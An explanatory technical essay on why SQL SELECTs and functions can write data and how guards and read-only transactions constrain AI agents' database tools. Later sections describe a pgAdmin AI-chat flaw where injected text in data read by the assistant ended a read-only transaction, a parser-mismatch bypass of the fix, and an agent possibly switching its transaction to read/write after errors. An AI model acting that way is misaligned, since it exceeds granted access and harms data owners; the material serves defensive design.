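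The rules would stop call C as the shop wrote it. *How to avoid this ORA-14551 error?* (814030, 2010), a post on Oracle's forum, describes nearly the same design. The user had added an INSERT to a function to log its arguments on each run, and a SELECT that used the function then failed. Oracle's *ORA-14551* gives the cause as an insert, update, delete or "select-for-update" inside a query. Oracle treats a SELECT that locks rows like an UPDATE here, which supports the earlier suggestion that guards should refuse FOR UPDATE.

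Oracle's error page also says the developer can get around the restriction by performing the write in an autonomous transaction, which starts inside another transaction but commits independently. Oracle's *OCI-14552* recommends the same method for changes to table definitions. The developer has to declare the autonomous transaction in the function's code, and the statement that calls the function doesn't change.

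With an autonomous transaction, call C would work in Oracle. Unlike in PostgreSQL, its log entry would survive a rollback of the agent's transaction, because the function would already have committed it. That suits an access log, since someone who looks up a customer and then rolls back has still seen the data. But it also means an operator could not rely on rolling back every transaction to make an agent's queries safe.

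So Oracle's rules prevent accidental writes in a SELECT but allow deliberate ones. This narrows what a guard has to check, because a function without the declaration can't change tables when a SELECT calls it. Morgan's Library's *Oracle Pragma Autonomous Transaction*, an independent reference page, notes that the only way to recognize functions with the declaration is to review their source code, and provides a query that searches the stored code for the keyword.

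Oracle raises the error when the running function reaches a statement that breaks the rules. A function whose only INSERT is in a rarely used branch may work for months before it fails, so a successful test doesn't prove that a function contains no writes.

### SQL Server, MySQL and SQLite

SQL Server restricts functions more tightly than PostgreSQL. A function can't have side effects, which Microsoft defines as permanent changes to something outside the function, such as modifying a table or sending email. It can change only its own variables, including temporary tables held in variables. It also can't build and execute SQL text. The shop's developers couldn't have written `customer_summary` as an ordinary SQL Server function and would probably have used a stored procedure.

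As an exception to Microsoft's rule, an SQL Server function can call an extended stored procedure, which runs compiled code from outside the database. SQL Server's restrictions on SQL statements don't limit what that code does. An operator relying on the rule should therefore check which extended procedures the agent's account can reach through functions.

MySQL lets developers label a function with one of four data-access characteristics. NO SQL means the function contains no SQL statements. CONTAINS SQL means it contains some, but they don't read or write data. READS SQL DATA means it reads data, and MODIFIES SQL DATA means it may write data. A guard could apparently look up the label and refuse every function marked MODIFIES SQL DATA.

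MySQL doesn't enforce the labels, though. The *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* calls them "advisory only". A function marked READS SQL DATA can still contain INSERT. MariaDB, a database developed from MySQL, also "does not check in any way" whether the label is correct, according to its *CREATE FUNCTION* page.

If a developer doesn't choose a label for a function, MySQL uses CONTAINS SQL, so a function that deletes rows can be labeled as neither reading nor writing data. The Model Context Protocol instead treats an unlabeled tool as one that may write. A guard for MySQL can sensibly refuse a function because it is labeled MODIFIES SQL DATA, but it shouldn't accept one because it has any of the other three labels.

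Unlike a database server, SQLite is a library that runs inside another program. That program can define SQL functions in its own programming language, and these can do anything the program can do. A guard could use SQLite's built-in test for whether a statement is read-only, but according to SQLite's *Determine If An SQL Statement Writes The Database*, the test covers only direct changes to the database file.

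The page gives an example of this limit, in which a program defines a function that executes any SQL text it receives. When a SELECT calls this function with a DELETE as its argument, the test still classifies the SELECT as read-only. In other cases, the test errs toward classifying statements as writes. It counts an UPDATE as a write even if no row matches its condition, and it classifies an EXPLAIN by the statement being explained. The test is therefore a good check of what the statement itself does, provided that the operator separately reviews the functions the program has added.

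### Procedures started by CALL or EXEC

A stored procedure is also named code in the database, but a program runs it with a dedicated statement, CALL in PostgreSQL and MySQL or EXEC in SQL Server, rather than as part of an expression. A guard can detect a direct procedure call more easily than a function call because it only needs to check the statement type.

Procedures can also commit transactions, which functions generally can't. MySQL forbids commits in functions, and MariaDB's *Stored Function Limitations* lists the same restriction. Once a procedure has committed its changes, the caller can't roll them back. If a procedure deletes old orders in batches, commits each batch and fails halfway through, the earlier deletions remain.

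A stored procedure can read data without changing any. One example in the MySQL manual just counts the cities in a country. A guard that refuses every CALL would refuse this one too, and the agent would have to write the count as a SELECT. That is usually a minor inconvenience, but some companies offer their reports only as procedures. An operator there can list the procedures that the agent may call, as with functions.

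A procedure can also run even if a guard refuses CALL and EXEC. A PostgreSQL function or trigger can contain a CALL. In SQL Server, EXEC is optional when the procedure's name comes first in the text, so a guard that searches for the keyword can miss the call. An allowlist of statement types avoids this problem because a bare procedure name isn't a SELECT.

### Which writes need approval

A database makes some writes as part of its normal operation. Paul Randal describes four examples from SQL Server in SQLskills' *How can a SELECT cause a database to change?* (2017).

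- **Creating statistics.** Before running a query, the optimizer estimates how many rows each step will return. To do this it uses statistics, which summarize the values in a column. If the shop ran SQL Server, call A might cause the server to create statistics for the `status` column and store them in the database.
- **Updating statistics.** If the statistics are out of date, the server refreshes them, either before it plans the query or afterwards in the background.
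- **Removing deleted records.** SQL Server often only marks a record as deleted at first. A later SELECT that reads the same part of the file can put the record on the list for a background task to remove.
- **Recording performance.** From SQL Server 2016 onward, a feature called Query Store can save measurements of each query in system tables.

During a SELECT, PostgreSQL itself may mark a stored row to show that the transaction that wrote it has committed, so later queries don't have to check again.

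A guard that counted these changes as writes would treat nearly every SELECT as a write. The person approving calls would learn nothing useful from the prompts, since an administrator has already decided whether to create statistics or record performance. The changes can make later queries faster or slower, but they don't alter the shop's order or customer data. The writes that matter for approval are those that change data people rely on, change what someone is allowed to do, interfere with other users, or reach outside the database.

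Call C has one effect of each kind. The log entry is close to housekeeping, because the developers want every lookup recorded and nobody would want to approve each entry. The count in `lookup_counts` is different because it can lead to a customer's orders being held. Before the developers added the fraud check, an operator could reasonably have let the agent run `customer_summary` without asking. The new trigger changed that, even though the function and the agent's call stayed the same. An operator who approves a function therefore has to review it again when the tables it writes to gain new triggers.

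## Can a function's effects be known before it runs?

A program can sometimes work out a function's effects in advance, because the database stores the code of most functions. But a function can call other functions or build SQL text while it runs, and some functions are compiled code that an outside program can't easily inspect. The developers of a PostgreSQL proxy faced this problem long before agents had SQL tools.

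### A proxy that had to sort SELECTs

Pgpool-II sits between applications and a group of PostgreSQL servers that hold the same data. It sends writes to the primary server and spreads reads across the primary and the replicas to share the load. Before it forwards a SELECT to any server, it therefore has to decide whether that SELECT might write.

The consequence of a wrong decision depends on the setup. If PostgreSQL itself copies changes from the primary to the replicas, a replica rejects the write and the application gets an error. Pgpool-II also has a mode in which the proxy keeps the servers identical by sending every write to all of them. In that mode, a SELECT that writes but reaches only one server changes the data on that server alone, without raising an error.

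In February 2010, Tatsuo Ishii asked on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, in a thread titled *function side effects*, whether the database could help Pgpool-II recognize functions that write. PostgreSQL already had three volatility labels for functions, and according to its manual, only functions labeled VOLATILE could modify the database. But that label also covers harmless functions such as `random()`, so treating every VOLATILE function as a write would send some queries to all the servers unnecessarily. Ishii proposed splitting VOLATILE into two labels, one for functions that write and one for functions that don't.

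### What the volatility labels promise

PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* describes a function's volatility label as "a promise to the optimizer", which plans how to run each query. The developer can choose the label when creating the function, and the default is VOLATILE.

| Label | Promise about results | Promise about writes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMUTABLE | The same arguments always give the same result | Doesn't modify the database | Adding two integers |
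| STABLE | The same arguments give the same result throughout one statement | Doesn't modify the database | `current_timestamp` |
| VOLATILE | None | None | `random()` |

The planner uses the label to decide how often to run the function. For a condition such as `x = 2 + 2`, PostgreSQL can do the addition once, during planning, because integer addition is IMMUTABLE. It can replace several calls to a STABLE function with one. It runs a VOLATILE function for every row that needs its value, which is why `random()` has that label. If PostgreSQL ran `random()` only once, a query that picked a random discount for each customer would give them all the same discount.

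PostgreSQL enforces part of the promise about writes. Since version 8.0, a STABLE or IMMUTABLE function written in SQL or a standard procedural language can't contain any SQL command except SELECT. If the shop's developers labeled `customer_summary` STABLE, its INSERT into the access log would fail.

However, they could move the INSERT into a second function, `log_lookup`, labeled VOLATILE, and have `customer_summary` call it with a SELECT. PostgreSQL would then accept the STABLE label on `customer_summary`, and every run would still write to the log. Because of this gap, the check is not "completely bulletproof", in the manual's words. The wrong label could also make the log incomplete, because the planner might run the function fewer times than the developers expected.

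Google's Spanner database has the same three categories as PostgreSQL, but Google Cloud's *Function volatility* defines them by whether a function returns the same result for the same arguments. A guard that uses the labels to identify functions that write in PostgreSQL may therefore not work in other databases.

### The objections to Ishii's proposal

Tom Lane replied that the labels are directives for the planner and that relying on them to protect a database's integrity would be "entirely unsafe". His example was a STABLE or IMMUTABLE function that calls a VOLATILE one, which PostgreSQL allows.

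Another participant, Kevin Grittner, suggested making such calls an error. Lane expected that to break existing applications, and Greg Stark explained why someone might want to make such a call. A function can set the random number generator's seed to a fixed value and then call `random()`. The function then returns the same result every time, although `random()` on its own doesn't. Stark said developers often build hash functions this way, and Grittner accepted the point.

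Stark's example shows why unpredictable results and writes need separate labels. A function can produce a predictable result from unpredictable parts, so it doesn't have to inherit their volatility. But it can't undo their writes. If `log_lookup` inserts a row, any function that calls it inserts that row too. Ishii asked for a property that a function would inherit from the functions it calls. Lane saw "some value" in a separate marker for functions without side effects, and Peter Eisentraut pointed out that the SQL standard already has one in the data-access labels that MySQL uses. Lane said the developers could consider a marker for a later release, but the PostgreSQL manual still lists only the original three volatility categories.

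Lane doubted that even a perfect marker would make Pgpool-II reliable. To find out which function a statement calls, the proxy would have to duplicate all of the server's parsing and session state, including the search order that determines which of two functions with the same name runs.

Álvaro Herrera pointed out that a proxy will miss user-defined operators if it examines only function calls. He concluded that the only way to find out whether a query writes is to ask the server about the whole query.

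Ishii agreed in general but thought a simpler method would work in practice. He argued that in most systems the functions in the database are part of the application, and people who trust the rest of their application have no reason to distrust those functions. Some functions would still have misleading labels, especially in closed-source packages from other vendors. He suggested that Pgpool-II keep a list of these functions, which he called "a boring task" but the best option he could think of.

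Ishii's argument depends on who writes the queries. In 2010 he could assume that the same developers wrote the functions and the application's statements, so a function missing from the list would matter only if one of them happened to use it. An agent writes its own statements and may copy SQL from a customer's message, whose author may be looking for unlisted functions. The shop can still trust its functions to do what its developers intended, but it has much less reason to expect that nobody will use an unlisted one.

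### From fixed names to a catalog lookup

Early versions of Pgpool-II had two function names built in, `nextval` and `setval`, which advance and set PostgreSQL's counters. Developers whose own functions wrote to the database had to put a special comment in front of every SELECT that called one. Pgpool-II also searched only the top level of a statement, so it missed `nextval` and `setval` inside subqueries.

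Version 3.0, released in September 2010, searched the whole syntax tree and let administrators supply their own function names in a denylist of functions that write and an allowlist of functions that don't. The proxy treated any function missing from the allowlist as a write.

In a worked example hosted by O'Reilly, a function named `test_insert` contains an INSERT but is missing from Pgpool-II's denylist. Pgpool-II therefore treats a SELECT that calls the function as a read and sends it to a read-only server, which returns an error. After the administrator adds `test_insert` to the denylist, later calls go to the right server.

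According to its manual, Pgpool-II accepts patterns in both lists, so an administrator can declare every function whose name starts with `get_` to be read-only. This saves typing, but the classification then depends on developers naming functions accurately. If the shop's developers had named their function `get_customer_summary`, the pattern would have classified it as a read even though it writes a log entry. The lists also match names as they appear in the query, so if some queries call `f1` and others call `public.f1`, the administrator has to list both.

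In *using volatility categories to determine whether a function is read only*, Ishii (2019) called Pgpool-II's function lists "a major headache for users" and proposed looking up each function's volatility label in the system catalog, the tables in which PostgreSQL describes its own contents. In *Using volatile property instead of black_function_list*, Ishii (2020) revised the plan so that administrators could exempt harmless VOLATILE functions such as `random()`. The final version is simpler and checks the labels only when both lists are empty. Ishii accepted that queries using `random()` would no longer go to replicas.

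Since version 4.2, Pgpool-II has checked the catalog for a VOLATILE function with the same name as each function in a SELECT, and cached the answer. Both lists are now empty by default, so this lookup is on unless an administrator fills one in (Ishii, 2020, *Implement automatic writing function detection by checking volatile property*). The same version renamed the lists `write_function_list` and `read_only_function_list` (*Fixing language in Pgpool-II 4.2*, 2020). The manual recommends the lookup over the lists.

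Pgpool-II therefore ended up using the labels in the way Lane had warned against. This is reasonable for spreading reads over replicas, because both kinds of error are mild. A VOLATILE function that writes nothing adds a little work to the primary, and a STABLE function that writes despite its label usually fails on a replica. A guard that uses the same lookup to approve an agent's calls on the primary has no such protection, because the primary will carry out the write.

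A guard can still use the labels as a first filter. VOLATILE is the default, so a guard that refuses VOLATILE functions also refuses functions whose developers never chose a label. It would refuse call C as the shop originally wrote it. But it would accept the version that hides the INSERT in `log_lookup`, so someone needs to check the code of any STABLE or IMMUTABLE function that the agent can call.

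Pgpool-II still depends on people for much of its information about effects. In one optional mode, administrators have to list by hand the other tables that a table's triggers write to. The proxy also still copies the server's parser, and the release notes for version 4.7 list the import of PostgreSQL 18's parser as a major change (Pgpool-II, 2025).

### Why no checker can be right about every function

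A program could read the function's code instead of trusting the developer's label. In *2 questions about volatile attribute of pg_proc*, Andy Fan asked PostgreSQL's developers whether the database could set the label itself. He suggested scanning functions written in PL/pgSQL, PostgreSQL's procedural language, for calls to VOLATILE functions.

Such a scan can find many writes. But no checker can correctly determine, for every function in a language with unrestricted loops, whether it writes data, because such a checker could also solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

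1. Suppose a checker exists that reads any function's code and always answers correctly whether running it will write.
2. Take any program that writes nothing. It might, for example, try one number after another and stop when it finds one with a certain property.
3. Build a function that first runs this program and then inserts a row in a table.
4. The function writes if the program eventually stops, and it never reaches the INSERT if the program runs forever. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether the program stops.
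5. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Real servers have limited memory, and operators usually limit how long a query may run, so in principle a checker could simulate the function until it either wrote something or reached one of those limits. But that would take about as much work as running the function, and the checker would also need a copy of all the data the function reads.

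The proof rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A checker can still find the INSERT in `customer_summary`, which is written in the function's code, and it can answer "unknown" when it can't tell. In practice, it probably gives that answer more often because information is missing than because a loop may never end. For instance, the function may be compiled C code, or it may run SQL text that it receives as an argument.

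### Following the calls

A cautious checker can follow a statement's calls from one function to the next. Programmers call the resulting map of which function calls which a call graph. For PostgreSQL, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect everything in the statement that can run code, including functions, operators, type conversions, views and row-security policies.
2. Ask the server which stored object each name refers to, using the agent's own session settings and the types of the arguments.
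3. Read each function's code and mark the function "may write" if it contains a command such as INSERT or DELETE.
4. Do the same for every function that it calls. Skip functions already on the map, so that two functions that call each other don't keep the checker in a loop.
5. Mark a function "unknown" if it builds SQL text while running or if the checker can't read its language. Built-in functions are mostly compiled code, so the checker needs a list of those that a person has reviewed.
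6. Pass the marks up to the callers. A function that calls one marked "may write" gets the same mark. A function that calls an "unknown" function becomes "unknown", unless it already has the stronger mark.

The guard can run a statement automatically if the checker finds neither mark and the other checks pass. Otherwise it asks a person.

In the shop's two-function version of call C, the checker starts at `customer_summary`, follows its call to `log_lookup` and finds the INSERT. It marks both functions "may write", even though `customer_summary` is labeled STABLE. Step 6 gives Pgpool-II's developers roughly the inherited property that Ishii wanted in 2010, without a new PostgreSQL label.

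The checker can also follow triggers. From the INSERT, it can look up the triggers on the access log, read the fraud check and find that it updates `lookup_counts`. The person approving `customer_summary` would then see a list of the tables it may change. When the developers add the fraud check, `lookup_counts` is added to that list, which is a good reason to ask the person again.

This method refuses some calls that wouldn't write anything. For example, a reporting function might insert a row only when its second argument is `'archive'`, but the checker marks every call to it "may write", including one that passes `'preview'`. A more sophisticated checker could track that argument's value, but it would be harder to build and still couldn't determine the effects of some functions.

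The results also go out of date. If a developer replaces `log_lookup`, the checker has to re-examine every function that depends on it. Even if it does this promptly, someone can replace a function in the short time between the check and the running of the agent's statement.

The number of functions classified as "unknown" will vary a lot between databases. A company that writes its functions in ordinary PL/pgSQL should have few, but one that relies on add-on packages written in C may have hundreds, and its staff would have to review the ones the agent needs.

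### Asking the database engine

Herrera's suggestion avoids much of this work because the server already has access to its own settings, functions and views. Database engines offer several ways to inspect a statement without running it, but none covers every effect.

SQLite's function `sqlite3_stmt_readonly` tests whether a statement is read-only, but it ignores changes made by application-defined functions. According to SQLite's documentation, it also ignores changes made through virtual tables, which look like ordinary tables but run the application's code. The test classifies COMMIT, ROLLBACK and ATTACH as read-only, although ATTACH connects another database file to the session. A guard that accepts everything the test classifies as read-only would let an agent open other database files, so it should also check the statement type.

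The answer can also depend on when the program checks. In the forum thread *sqlite3_stmt_readonly is dependent on the current database* (2021), a user compiled a statement that creates a table only if the table doesn't exist. The table did exist, so SQLite reported the statement as read-only. The user then dropped the table, and SQLite still reported the statement as read-only, although running it would now have created the table. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, first wondered whether sqlite3_stmt_readonly needed a third result meaning "maybe", and worried that a change might break older applications. He then changed it to always treat this kind of statement as a possible write.

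**SQLite's authorizer.** SQLite can give a guard much more detail through an authorizer, a function that the application supplies. According to *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks*, SQLite calls this function repeatedly while compiling a statement, each time describing one action, such as reading a particular column, inserting into a table or using a function. The authorizer can allow the action, reject the whole statement, or hide a column so that the query runs but returns empty values for it. If the shop used SQLite, an authorizer could let call E run without revealing any email addresses.

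The authorizer gets more information than a parser does. If a view or trigger causes an action, SQLite passes the name of that view or trigger along with the description of the action. A guard can therefore detect, before either change happens, that an UPDATE on the orders table will also insert a row in an archive. Since a change by drh (2006), which is Hipp's username, SQLite has also reported each function that a statement uses.

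For functions that the application defines, SQLite's authorizer receives only the name, which doesn't show what the function does. Refusing unlisted names solves most of this problem. If a listed function runs SQL on the same connection, SQLite calls the authorizer again when it compiles that SQL, so the guard can still reject a DELETE. Once the function is running, however, the guard can't stop it from deleting a file or opening a separate connection.

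The application also has to leave the authorizer in place while the statement runs. SQLite normally calls the authorizer only during compilation, but it may recompile the statement during the run if a table definition has changed.

BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse, offers a dry run that checks a query without running it. Developers mostly use it to estimate how much data a query will read, but the response can also contain the statement type. Google warns that it may add new types, so a guard should accept SELECT and refuse any unfamiliar type. The existing types in Google Cloud's *JobStatistics.QueryStatistics.StatementType* include EXPORT_DATA, for statements that save query results outside BigQuery, and SCRIPT, for text that contains several statements. The SCRIPT label doesn't show what those statements do.

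The response also lists the tables that a query refers to, so a guard can check whether the agent should have access to them. The list may be incomplete if the query refers to more than 50 tables. As in other databases, a SELECT query can have side effects. BigQuery lets developers define remote functions that send data to a program outside BigQuery, and a query that calls one is still a SELECT.

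For call B, PostgreSQL's plain EXPLAIN returns a plan that includes a step deleting from the orders table. For a query on a view, the plan shows the tables behind the view. But the plan doesn't show what happens inside most functions or list the triggers that a write will set off. For call C, it shows little more than that PostgreSQL will compute one row.

Asking for a plan can cause a write. PostgreSQL may run an IMMUTABLE function during planning if its arguments are constants, and EXPLAIN includes planning. If the shop's developers had mistakenly labeled the two-function version of `customer_summary` IMMUTABLE, an agent that asked only for the plan of call C could add a row to the access log. Pgpool-II treats every plain EXPLAIN as a read, which is correct as long as the functions are labeled correctly. A guard that uses EXPLAIN to check untrusted functions should run it on a connection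 that can't write.

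## What does a read-only transaction or session prevent?

The easiest way to prevent a connection from writing is to have the database block writes. If a client opens a transaction with `BEGIN READ ONLY`, PostgreSQL refuses a fixed set of commands until that transaction ends. The server checks each command when it runs, so nobody has to predict what a function will do.

### What PostgreSQL refuses

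PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a page of the manual for version 18, lists these commands:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, unless they would write to a temporary table, which belongs to one session and disappears when that session ends
- every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command
- COMMENT (which attaches a description to a table or other object), GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE, and EXECUTE (which runs a statement that the session prepared earlier), if the command they would run is itself on the list

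The refusal applies to every statement run in the transaction, including those that don't appear in the agent's text. A function and any triggers it sets off run in the caller's transaction, so when call C reaches the INSERT in `customer_summary`, PostgreSQL raises an error and the lookup fails. The function's owner has permission to write to the log, but definer's rights change only the role, and the transaction is still read-only. The INSERT also fails if it is moved into `log_lookup` or if its SQL text is built while the function runs.

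Of the shop's six calls, a read-only transaction lets A, D and E run and stops B, C and F. The syntax-tree allowlist gave the same result, but it refused C only because nobody had approved the function, whereas the transaction refuses C because the function tries to write. The transaction is therefore more precise than a checker that analyzes code before it runs. For example, a reporting function that inserts a row only when its argument is `'archive'` can still run in a read-only transaction when the argument is `'preview'`.

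This precision doesn't help the shop with call C. The shop's developers want staff to look up customers and each lookup to be logged, but in a read-only transaction, trying to write the log entry makes the whole lookup fail.

### What the list leaves open

The manual calls this "a high-level notion of read-only" and warns that some writes to disk can still happen. The PostgreSQL 7.4 manual already had almost the same list and warning. A database writes to disk for many harmless reasons, so disk writes matter less to an operator than several other effects that the list permits, which don't involve writing to this database's disk at all.

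| Effect | Does PostgreSQL permit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rows in an existing temporary table | Yes | The list exempts temporary tables |
| Creating a temporary table | No | The list includes every CREATE |
| Advancing or setting a counter | No | The counter functions make their own check |
| Exporting data with COPY TO | Yes | The list includes only COPY FROM |
| Changing a session setting | Yes | SET is not on the list |
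| Taking an advisory lock | Yes | The lock doesn't change any table |
| Canceling a query or ending another session | Yes | The function sends a signal to another process |
| Changing data in another database | Yes | The other connection has its own transaction |

Wherever the answer is yes, the agent's role still needs the relevant permission.

The agent can write to an existing temporary table inside a read-only transaction, but it can't create one there. People easily get this wrong. In Joshua Drake's 2006 thread *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;* on a PostgreSQL mailing list, Tom Lane recalled that read-only transactions could create temporary tables, but Michael Fuhr got an error when he tried it.

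In a read-only transaction, `nextval` and `setval` raise an error unless the counter is temporary, so an agent can't use up the shop's order numbers. SELECT with FOR UPDATE also fails. The manual's list omits both restrictions, but an operator can confirm them on a test server in a minute.

COPY TO is the most serious gap. A read-only transaction blocks none of its forms, including the one that starts a program on the server, which was behind the second AWS flaw.

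ROLLBACK undoes a changed setting if the transaction is still open, but it doesn't release a session-level advisory lock or reverse the last two effects in the table.

PostgreSQL's developers have disagreed about which commands should count as read-only. In January 2020 Peter Eisentraut suggested a rough test, which Lane quoted in his reply. Under this test, a command is not read-only if it changes the data or table definitions in a way that would show up in the output of pg_dump, PostgreSQL's backup program. The test agrees with most entries in the table. For example, a backup records the position of each counter but not that somebody canceled a query. Eisentraut also counted ALTER SYSTEM as read-only, although it writes to one of the server's configuration files. Lane thought only a very narrow reading could justify this.

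Robert Haas began the discussion *our checks for read-only queries are not great* by reporting a bug. PostgreSQL kept a list of commands forbidden in read-only transactions, but developers had added six new kinds of command without adding them to the list. Anyone with the necessary privileges could therefore create or alter a row-security policy in a read-only transaction. Any denylist can have such omissions, even when the developers who maintain it also write the commands. The notes to Haas's fix, PostgreSQL's *Fix problems with "read only query" checks*, explain that the new code should report an error for any command it doesn't recognize, so that developers notice later omissions.

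### MySQL and SQLite

A read-only transaction in MySQL similarly can't modify or lock any table that other transactions can see, according to Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual*. It can change rows in temporary tables but can't change table definitions. After rejecting a write, MySQL keeps the transaction open and read-only, so the agent can run its next query. PostgreSQL instead rejects everything after an error until the client rolls back.

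MySQL transactions are easier to end by accident. Oracle lists dozens of MySQL statements that commit the current transaction without containing the word COMMIT. One of them, START TRANSACTION, commits any open transaction and begins a new one, which is read/write unless someone has changed the default. A guard that checks only for COMMIT and ROLLBACK would miss it.

SQLite's `query_only` setting applies to the whole connection. drh (2013) introduced it to "turn write capabilities on and off", and in *queryonly.test*, part of SQLite's own test suite, an INSERT and a DELETE both fail while it is on. But anything that can run SQL on the connection can also turn the setting off.

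Roué (2025) reported on SQLite's forum that merely compiling the statement that turns `query_only` off can disable the protection. His program compiled the statement, reset it without executing it, and could then write again. A guard that compiles an agent's statement to check whether it is read-only may therefore remove the protection while deciding whether to refuse the statement. An authorizer can reject the statement before it takes effect. Opening the database file in read-only mode is simpler, since no SQL statement can reverse that.

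### How pgAdmin's read-only transaction failed

pgAdmin is a graphical program for managing PostgreSQL databases. pgAdmin (2026) added an AI chat in version 9.13, released in March. NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, published on 18 June with a severity of 9.4, describes the assistant's SQL tool. It opened a read-only transaction, sent the model's text to the server, and then rolled the transaction back.

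The tool did not limit the text to one statement. According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, if the text contains a command that ends the transaction, the server closes the read-only transaction and runs the remaining statements in a new one. The new transaction uses the session's default mode, normally read/write, and commits automatically if nothing fails. pgAdmin sent its ROLLBACK after that commit, so it could not undo the changes.

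The design error was to rely on a restriction that one SQL command starts and another ends, while allowing the model's untrusted text to contain any SQL command. An attacker without access to pgAdmin could exploit this by writing something that the assistant might read, such as a value in a row. The attacker's statements then ran with all the permissions of the pgAdmin user's role. If that role was a superuser, the statements could also start programs on the database server.

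Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had reported the same flaw in Anthropic's early reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which still had about 21,000 downloads per week after Anthropic retired it.

### One statement per request

pgAdmin's developers needed more than one attempt to repair the flaw. pgAdmin 9.16, announced on 19 June, checked the text before sending it. A Python parser called sqlparse had to find exactly one statement, starting with SELECT, WITH, EXPLAIN, SHOW, VALUES or TABLE.

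NVD's *CVE-2026-17351 Detail*, from 31 July, explains why this failed. With certain punctuation, sqlparse and PostgreSQL ended a quoted string at different points. The guard therefore parsed the input as one SELECT, while the server parsed it as several statements, one of which ended the transaction. This kind of mismatch makes general-purpose parsers risky in a guard.

The developers then tried to rely on the one-statement limit in PostgreSQL's extended query protocol. They set psycopg, the library that connects pgAdmin to the database, to prepare the statement first, which uses that protocol. But under pgAdmin's default settings, psycopg silently ignores this option and uses the simple protocol, so the proposed fix would have changed nothing for most users.

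The final repair enables preparation for the connection itself, which the assistant uses only once. In a test on a live PostgreSQL 18 server, the text that had previously got through produced an error. According to pgAdmin's *Version 9.17* (2026), the repaired version came out on 30 July, nearly five months after the chat became available. The middle attempt shows why it is worth testing a repair with its default settings on a real server.

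A single statement can still be a COMMIT, which ends the restriction, but the next command the server receives is the tool's own ROLLBACK, and the next call starts a new read-only transaction. The ROLLBACK also immediately follows a command that switches the transaction back to read/write, which PostgreSQL accepts only before the transaction's first query. A stored procedure can't end the restriction by committing, because PostgreSQL rejects a commit inside a procedure if the caller opened the transaction with BEGIN.

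This reasoning holds only if the tool opens a new transaction for each call. A tool that keeps one open for several calls, for example so that every query sees the same data, also has to refuse transaction commands and SET. pgAdmin's list of first words already blocks these, and it also blocks COPY, which the one-statement rule would allow.

### A clean session for each call

Opening a database connection takes time, so many programs keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. Whatever one call leaves behind in a session is still there for the next call on that connection, and that call may come from another user.

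Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with the reference server. A call escaped the read-only transaction and set the session's query time limit to one millisecond. Any later query on that connection failed if it ran longer than that, until the pool discarded the connection. Restricting the account's permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because any role can change that setting for its own session.

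If each request were limited to one statement, the tool's ROLLBACK would restore the time limit. But an advisory lock would survive, as would anything else that belongs to the session rather than the transaction. Datadog's patch therefore uses a prepared statement and closes the session after each call. pgAdmin's single-use connection has the same effect.

Each call then needs a new connection, which adds the delay of logging in and starting a server process. That delay is probably too small to notice for an agent that waits seconds for its language model between calls. A busy service could instead keep its connection pool and reset each session between calls with PostgreSQL's DISCARD ALL command, but it would have to send that command reliably, including after errors.

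### A default that the user can change

An operator can also make every transaction read-only by default. The PostgreSQL setting is `default_transaction_read_only`, which an administrator can apply to the whole server, one database or one role. The tool then doesn't have to open each transaction in read-only mode.

But `default_transaction_read_only` only sets a default. According to the manual, any transaction can override it, and the user can also turn it off for the rest of the session. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, a page in a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, recommends it for avoiding accidental changes but says it is "not really a security setting".

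In Drake's thread, Fuhr wrote that he had two accounts with identical permissions, one of which was read-only by default. He used that one when he wanted to look around without changing anything by mistake. Granting narrower permissions would be more secure, he wrote, but he would have to remember to set them correctly on every object. Lane called read-only transactions "pretty useless from a protection standpoint" and said PostgreSQL had them because the SQL standard required them.

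Fuhr's method works because he doesn't want to get around his own setting. An agent isn't malicious either, but it does try to get past errors. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL. When PostgreSQL returns an error, the system sends the full message to the language model and runs the model's corrected query, up to a set number of times. If the error is that the transaction is read-only, a model may reasonably conclude that it should make the transaction read/write. Ijaz's system makes all its connections read-only through the library that connects to the database. How well this prevents writes depends on whether the model's SQL can change the mode back on the same connection.

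### Cloud SQL's read-only sessions

Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL, Google Cloud's managed database service, has a stricter read-only mode called `cloudsql_session_read_only`, which the user may not be able to switch off. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* recommends it for sessions that use MCP tools, among other uses.

In a read-only session, Cloud SQL blocks writes mainly by issuing no new transaction IDs, rather than by checking a list of commands. PostgreSQL gives an ID to each transaction that changes data and stores it with the rows that the transaction writes. A transaction that only reads doesn't need one. Without an ID, no INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or change to a table definition can go ahead, however it started. A command that the developers forgot to list, as in Haas's report, would still fail. Ending the transaction, as in the attack on pgAdmin, wouldn't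 help an attacker, because the next transaction couldn't get an ID either.

The one exception is when a client turns on read-only mode in the middle of a transaction that can already write. Basic writes then continue to work until that transaction ends, so the client should set the mode before doing anything else.

Some side effects don't need a transaction ID, so the mode blocks several other things separately:

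- statements such as VACUUM, which cleans up deleted rows, and NOTIFY, which sends a message to other sessions
- functions and procedures that have the VOLATILE label and consist of compiled code, either built into PostgreSQL or written in C
- foreign data wrappers, which make data on other systems look like local tables
- every function or procedure that the customer has written in a procedural language such as PL/pgSQL

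The second item covers the functions that cancel queries, end sessions and turn a replica into a primary server. That item and the block on foreign data wrappers close most of the gaps in the earlier table. Exports aren't on the list, and the mode doesn't limit what the agent may read, so calls D and E still run.

The rule for compiled code relies on volatility labels, which PostgreSQL's developers warned against using for protection. The risk is smaller here than in a proxy, because a mislabeled function still can't write to the database without a transaction ID. But PostgreSQL can't check the label on a C function. If the author of an add-on package labeled a function that sends data over the network as STABLE, the rule wouldn't stop it.

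An operator can make exceptions with security labels, which are short markings that PostgreSQL stores with an object. The label `allow` permits a VOLATILE compiled function, and `deny` forbids a function. The labels act as a function allowlist that the server enforces. Each label applies to a particular function, which avoids the ambiguity in a guard's lists when two functions share a name.

### What the stricter mode costs

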